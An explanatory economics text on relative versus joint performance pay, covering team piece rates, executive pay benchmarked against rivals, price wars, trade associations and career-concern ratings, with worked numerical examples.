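The Continental study compared a shared bonus with no bonus. Barton Hamilton, Jack Nickerson and Hideo Owan (2003) more closely compared individual and shared pay by studying a California garment factory that moved from individual piece rates to team piece rates. Productivity rose by 14% on average. Many of the most productive workers were among the first to join teams, even though some of them earned less as a result. Teams with a wider range of ability were more productive than teams with the same average ability but a narrower range, perhaps because the better workers taught the rest.

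The factory changed how people worked as well as how it paid them. Sewers had worked separately on bundles of garments, but in teams they could help each other and move to wherever work was piling up. The 14% gain reflects both changes, so it doesn't show how much the new pay scheme contributed. It does show that shared pay need not lower productivity when people can help each other.

*Improving Coordination in Teams*, a recent experiment published in *Management Science*, tested the effect of adding individual relative evaluation to team pay in highly interdependent teams. With the addition, participants were less uncertain about whether their teammates would work, help or do harm, and coordination and team output improved.

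A reward for outperforming a colleague addresses the stag hunt that joint evaluation creates. As in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the reward motivates an agent most when the colleague is likely to shirk. The agents all know this about each other, so each can be more confident that the others will work.

Someone who harmed a teammate here also put his own team pay at risk. Agents in the laboratory contests on sabotage had no shared reward to lose, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with that evidence.

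### What the employers paid

The theory is about which scheme gets the same work for the least money. Most workplace studies measure output instead, though the two studies of fruit pickers are partial exceptions. A scheme that raises output may also cost more.

On the British farm, pickers harvested 59% more per hour after the switch to piece rates, while their daily pay stayed about the same. Labour cost per kilogram fell by about 37%, so the farm kept almost all of the gain from the pickers' extra effort. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that the piece rate in Pakistan cost the firm no more than the prizes did and was profitable, while the prizes brought in slightly less revenue than they cost.

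Even these figures come from particular contracts, not the cheapest version of each scheme. The Pakistani firm chose its prizes and piece rate partly to keep the highest possible earnings similar under both schemes, and nobody tested whether smaller or more numerous prizes would have worked as well. Agranov and Tergiman chose the best terms for each scheme, but only for agents who behaved as the theory assumes. A principal who expected students to choose 25 instead of 41 would have offered different prizes.

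The studies also provide little evidence about what happens when people can choose their employer. Edward Lazear found that output per worker at a windscreen-fitting company rose by 44% after it replaced hourly wages with piece rates, but about half of the gain came from changes in who worked there. The British farm's pickers held permits that allowed them to work only for that farm, so their main alternative was to go home. If they could easily have moved to a neighbouring farm, their employer might have had to share more of the gain with them.

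## How do labour and product markets change the answer?

The British fruit pickers could work for only one farm, but chief executives can move to another company, and their companies compete for the same customers. Much of the same luck also affects all companies in an industry, so an executive should usually earn less when rivals do well. Economists have found this pattern less often than they expected.

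### How much executives' pay depends on rivals

An early study, Gibbons and Murphy (1990), *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers*, found evidence of relative evaluation among 1,668 chief executives at 1,049 companies from 1974 to 1986. For a given level of company performance, executives received smaller raises and were less likely to keep their jobs when the industry and the stock market did well. According to the working paper, Gibbons and Murphy (1989), the comparison was more often with the market than with the industry.

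Aggarwal and Samwick (1999), in *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*, found the opposite. Executives' pay rose with rivals' performance, and the effect was stronger in more competitive industries. DeMarzo and Kaniel list many other studies that reject the theory's prediction, and most of those studies also find that pay rises when other firms do well.

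Relative pay has since become common in written contracts. The usual measure compares a company's total shareholder return (the change in its share price plus dividends) with that of other companies. Equilar's *Executive Incentive Plans* (2026) finds this measure in 70.4% of chief executives' long-term plans at 500 large US companies. *From Common Practice to Differentiated Design* (Colucci, 2025) counts individual awards and finds it in 58% of the performance share awards to S&P 500 chief executives.

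These figures overstate how much pay depends on rivals. FW Cook's *2025 Top 250 Report* (2025) notes that some companies now use relative return only to adjust an award that mainly depends on other targets. *Crushing the Competition* (Bongioanni, Pellegrino and Shen, 2025) analysed more than 350,000 executive contracts from 2006 to 2021 and found that only about 10% of the performance goals were relative. Of the companies with relative pay in 2021, roughly 40% compared themselves only with a stock index, such as the S&P 500. Comparison with an index removes the effect of economy-wide luck on pay, but it can leave an oil executive's pay exposed to the oil price.

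One possible reason for paying executives more when rivals succeed is that their effort matters more in good times. Economists have proposed several others.

### Relative pay and price wars

Aggarwal and Samwick argue that relative pay makes managers compete too hard. Suppose a price cut would cost a company $1 million in profit and its rival $3 million. A manager who receives 2% of his own company's profit, minus 1% of the rival's, loses $20,000 and gains $30,000, so he cuts the price. If he instead received 2% of his own company's profit plus 1% of the rival's, the price cut would cost him $50,000. Shareholders may therefore prefer to reward him for the rival's success, especially if the rival can see his contract and responds by competing less hard.

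This explanation fits Aggarwal and Samwick's finding that rivals' results count for more in competitive industries. A 2022 study by Feichter, Moers and Timmermans also linked relative pay to more aggressive competition. Evidence from cartels is harder to interpret. Bloomfield, Marvao and Spagnolo found in *Relative Performance Evaluation, Sabotage and Collusion* that companies in illegal cartels used relative pay more often, perhaps because a cartel already restrains the price wars that relative pay would encourage. Jonathan Karpoff objected that relative pay should itself undermine a stable cartel. Ha, Ma and Žaldokas found that when US antitrust enforcement weakened, companies tied executives' pay more closely to the success of local rivals, which is closer to Aggarwal and Samwick's theory.

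The amounts at stake seem small on average. Bongioanni and colleagues simulated competition among listed US companies with and without relative pay. Current contracts lowered profits by about 0.1% and raised consumers' gains by about the same percentage. Greater emphasis on relative goals roughly doubled the overall benefit to society, to about 0.1%. Fear of price wars is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although a company with one close rival could have much more to lose than average.

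### Managers who compare their pay

DeMarzo and Kaniel showed that if managers compare their pay, a single principal can reward them for their peers' success without losing any profit. But executives at different companies have separate boards, and each board ignores how its executive's pay affects executives elsewhere.

A simplified version without risk shows the effect. Suppose an effort of a produces output worth a and costs a manager a²/2. If managers made no comparisons, each board would choose an effort of 1, pay 0.5 to cover its cost and keep 0.5. Now suppose each manager compares his pay with his peers' average, giving theirs a third of the weight he gives his own. In DeMarzo and Kaniel's formula, a raise of 1 is then worth 1.5 to him if his peers' pay stays the same. Each board expects to get extra effort for a smaller raise, so all of them choose an effort of 1.5. But pay rises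 at every firm, so no manager gains relative to his peers. Each board pays 1.125 for output of 1.5, and its profit falls to 0.375.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from managers inside conglomerates. Ran Duchin, Amir Goldberg and Denis Sosyura found that division managers earned more when other divisions did well. The link was stronger between managers who belonged to the same social clubs or had attended the same universities, as we would expect if managers compare themselves with people they know. But the study concerns colleagues within one company, and chief executives of rival companies may care less about each other's pay.

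### Results that companies produce together

Cabezon, Hoberg and Neretina (2026), in *Trade Associations and Shared Industry Governance*, suggest that relative pay discourages executives from working on projects that benefit a whole industry, such as common standards or a joint advertising campaign. If a manager receives 0.3 for each unit of his own company's results, minus 0.2 for each unit of the average result of other companies in his trade association, a joint project that raises every member's results by 1 earns him only 0.1. If the 0.2 were added instead of subtracted, the same project would earn him 0.5.

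In the model, fellow members' results should affect a manager's pay as much as his own company's do. This exact equality depends on a doubtful step, which treats a manager's ordinary work as if it also raised other members' results. The basic argument doesn't depend on that step, and it predicts that companies will avoid penalising executives for fellow members' success but will still compare them with non-members.

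The data fit this prediction well. Cabezon and colleagues combined pay records from 1999 to 2023 with association memberships taken from archived websites. They report in a summary for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, that each additional membership is associated with a 17% decline in the use of relative evaluation. The decline is limited to comparisons with fellow members. Executives also earned more when fellow members did well and less when non-members did well.

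Companies choose whether to join an association, so members might have paid their executives differently anyway. To address this, Cabezon and colleagues predicted each company's memberships from those of companies in other sectors that were nearby or had connected directors. A change within the industry is then less likely to have caused both the memberships and the pay.

This finding does not rule out the other two explanations. An association can help its members keep prices high, and Cabezon and colleagues say their theory applies whether the gains come from efficiency or from market power. Members also tend to use each other as benchmarks when they set pay, so their executives may be especially aware of what the others earn. The finding is strong evidence that companies treat some rivals differently from others, but weaker evidence of why they do so.

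### When the winner takes the market

*Designing Managerial Incentives in Competitive Markets* (Ivars, 2026) models two firms that each employ one manager, with each owner seeing both managers' results. The correlation between the results determines the cheapest contract, as it does when both agents work for one principal. Competition between the firms determines whether a manager's effort is worth paying for.

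Suppose a firm earns Π if its manager succeeds and the rival's fails, and nothing otherwise. At γ = 0.08, the cheapest contract pays the manager only for succeeding alone. If the rival's manager works, the manager's effort raises the chance of succeeding alone from 0.04 to 0.16, so that effort is worth 0.12Π to the owner.

| | Rival's manager works | Rival's manager shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Value of effort to the owner | 0.12Π | 0.21Π |
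| Bonus for succeeding alone | 8.33 | 4.76 |
| Expected pay | 1.33 | 1.62 |
| Effort is worth paying for if Π is at least | 11.1 | 7.7 |

If Π is 10, each owner wants her manager to work only if the rival's manager shirks. In equilibrium, one firm pays for effort and the other does not. Relative evaluation would be the cheapest scheme for both firms, but only one uses it. If owners could offer only individual bonuses, which cost 2, both would pay for effort only if Π were at least 16.7.

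Ivars suggests that relative pay may be rare partly because effort is not always worth its cost. This could explain why some firms offer weak incentives, but not why executives with strong incentives often earn more when rivals succeed. The separation between form and use also depends on managers' pay not directly affecting how firms compete. In Aggarwal and Samwick's theory it does, because the contract changes the prices managers choose.

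In other markets, a rival's success can make effort more valuable. For example, if two firms sell complementary goods such as printers and ink, a cheaper printer can increase the profit from making cheaper ink.

### Working to impress the next employer

Many civil servants receive no bonus for good results, but they still have a reason to work hard if future employers will treat those results as evidence of talent. Economists call such incentives *career concerns*. An agent's reward is then whatever future employers offer him, and the principal can influence it only through what she tells them.

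Fleckinger et al. show how a colleague's results can weaken this incentive. Suppose two agents are either both talented or both untalented, with equal probability, and nobody knows which. A talented agent always succeeds if he works and succeeds half the time if he shirks. An untalented agent succeeds half the time if he works and never if he shirks. A success is worth 10. Future employers offer a fixed wage, so they expect the agent to shirk once he has the job. They would pay 5 for an agent they knew to be talented and nothing for one they knew to be untalented.

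| | Employers see only his result | Employers see both results |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a job offer | His own success | Joint success |
| Chance that he is talented, given that outcome | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| Wage offered | 3.33 | 4.00 |
| Expected future wage if he works | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Expected future wage if he shirks | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Gain from working | 1.67 | 1.50 |

When an agent shirks but succeeds by luck, he benefits if his colleague also succeeds, because the colleague's success helps convince employers that both are talented. The agent is free riding on a shared reputation. Employers create a form of joint evaluation simply by using all the evidence they have.

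Relative evaluation can even remove employees' reason to work if their only motive is to impress future employers. *Collective vs. Relative Performance Evaluation with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2024) describes a manager who hires two people with the same unknown ability and promises to tell future employers only the difference between their results. Their shared ability cancels out of that difference, along with any other common influence, so it reveals nothing about their talent.

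The manager could instead report a rating equal to an agent's own result plus λ times the colleague's result. Suppose each result is the sum of talent, effort and independent luck, and both agents have the same talent, which has a variance of 1. The table shows how much an extra unit of effort adds to an agent's expected future wage.

| What future employers see | Luck has a variance of 3 | Luck has a variance of 1/3 |
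|---|---|---|
| Only the difference between the results (λ = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Both results | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Only his own result (λ = 0) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| The best rating | 0.26 (λ = 0.22) | 0.82 (λ = −0.29) |

When luck has a variance of 3, an agent's own result is a poor guide to his talent. Adding some of his colleague's result makes the rating a better guide to the talent they share, so employers respond to it more. When luck has a variance of only 1/3, his own result is already a good guide. Deducting part of his colleague's result then makes ratings vary less, so the effect of an extra unit of effort is larger relative to that variation.

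*Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2026) replaces the earlier paper and extends it to any number of agents and almost any kind of rating. It also allows for shared luck, which favours relative ratings for the usual reason. If luck has three times the variance of talent and the agents' talents have a correlation of 0.9, the best rating rewards an agent for a colleague's success when the correlation of their luck is below 0.3 and penalises the agent for it when the correlation is higher. A manager therefore needs to know whether her staff's results move together because of similar talent or similar conditions.

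### Who sees the ratings

These ratings are *confidential*, meaning that each agent's future employers see only his own. If ratings are *public*, every employer sees all of them and can combine them to learn more about each agent. A manager then can't limit what an agent's future employers see to the information that would best motivate him.

If the agents have similar effort costs, Yildirim finds that the best public rating reveals all the results. In the example with more luck, the reward for an extra unit of effort therefore falls from 0.26 to 0.20. Agents expect the same average wage under public and confidential ratings, because employers pay for expected talent and ratings don't change how talented the agents are. Agents prefer public ratings because they work less under them, while the principal prefers confidential ones.

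When effort costs differ widely between agents, the principal may do better to publish less. In one of Yildirim's examples with three agents, the third agent's effort cost is a ninth of each of the others'. If their talents have a correlation of 0.6, the best public ratings reveal little more than the third agent's result and the difference between the other two. Employers learn which of those two did better, but almost nothing about how well they did as a pair. This weakens the first two agents' incentives and strengthens the third's.

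Microsoft and General Electric had stopped ranking employees against each other by the mid-2010s, but Google, Meta and Amazon have strengthened such comparisons since 2022. Yildirim quotes a report that Microsoft's best developers avoided working together because strong colleagues would lower their rankings. The theory covers only the effect on future job offers, but these companies also pay bonuses.

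About 60% of US private-sector workers say their employer forbids or discourages talk about pay. This fits the prediction that principals prefer confidentiality, but employers may have other reasons for secrecy, such as a stronger position in wage negotiations. There is more direct evidence from Colombia that employers learn about an agent from the agent's peers. Employers there paid more to graduates of colleges with strong students, but the college's reputation mattered less after a national exam began to measure each graduate's own skills.

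### Agents who can take their clients with them

Sometimes another employer will pay for an agent's results as well as his talent. A lawyer may take clients with him when he leaves, and a software developer may take code he can sell to a competitor. Fleckinger and colleagues suppose that an agent who succeeds can leave and sell his result for s. To keep him, the principal must pay him at least s after every success, regardless of his colleague's result.

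At γ = 0.08, the principal would prefer to pay the agent only for succeeding alone. If she must also pay s for joint success, she can reduce the bonus for succeeding alone to 8.33 − 1.5s and still motivate the agent, but her expected payment rises to 1.33 + 0.2s.

| What the agent could get elsewhere (s) | Pay for succeeding alone | Pay for joint success | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.33 | 0 | 1.33 |
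| 1 | 6.83 | 1.00 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 5.33 | 2.00 | 1.73 |
| 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.40 |

The two payments move closer together as s rises and are equal at s = 3.33. From there on, the principal uses individual evaluation. Above that value, keeping the agent costs more than motivating him. At γ = −0.08, the saving from joint evaluation also disappears when s reaches 3.33. Kvaløy and Olsen found in 2012 that the ability to leave with part of the output also favours individual evaluation among colleagues who work together repeatedly, although joint evaluation would otherwise be best for them.

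The payments converge because s is the same whether or not the colleague succeeds. But outside offers may be higher when the whole industry is doing well. Suppose an agent could get 4 elsewhere if both agents succeed but only 1 if he succeeds alone. At γ = 0.08, the principal has to pay him 4 for joint success to match his outside offer, and then needs to pay only 2.33 for succeeding alone to make him work. This scheme costs her 2.13 and is joint evaluation, even though the correlation favours relative evaluation. Charles Himmelberg and Glenn Hubbard (2000) and Paul Oyer (2004) used such outside offers to explain why executives' pay rises when other companies do well.
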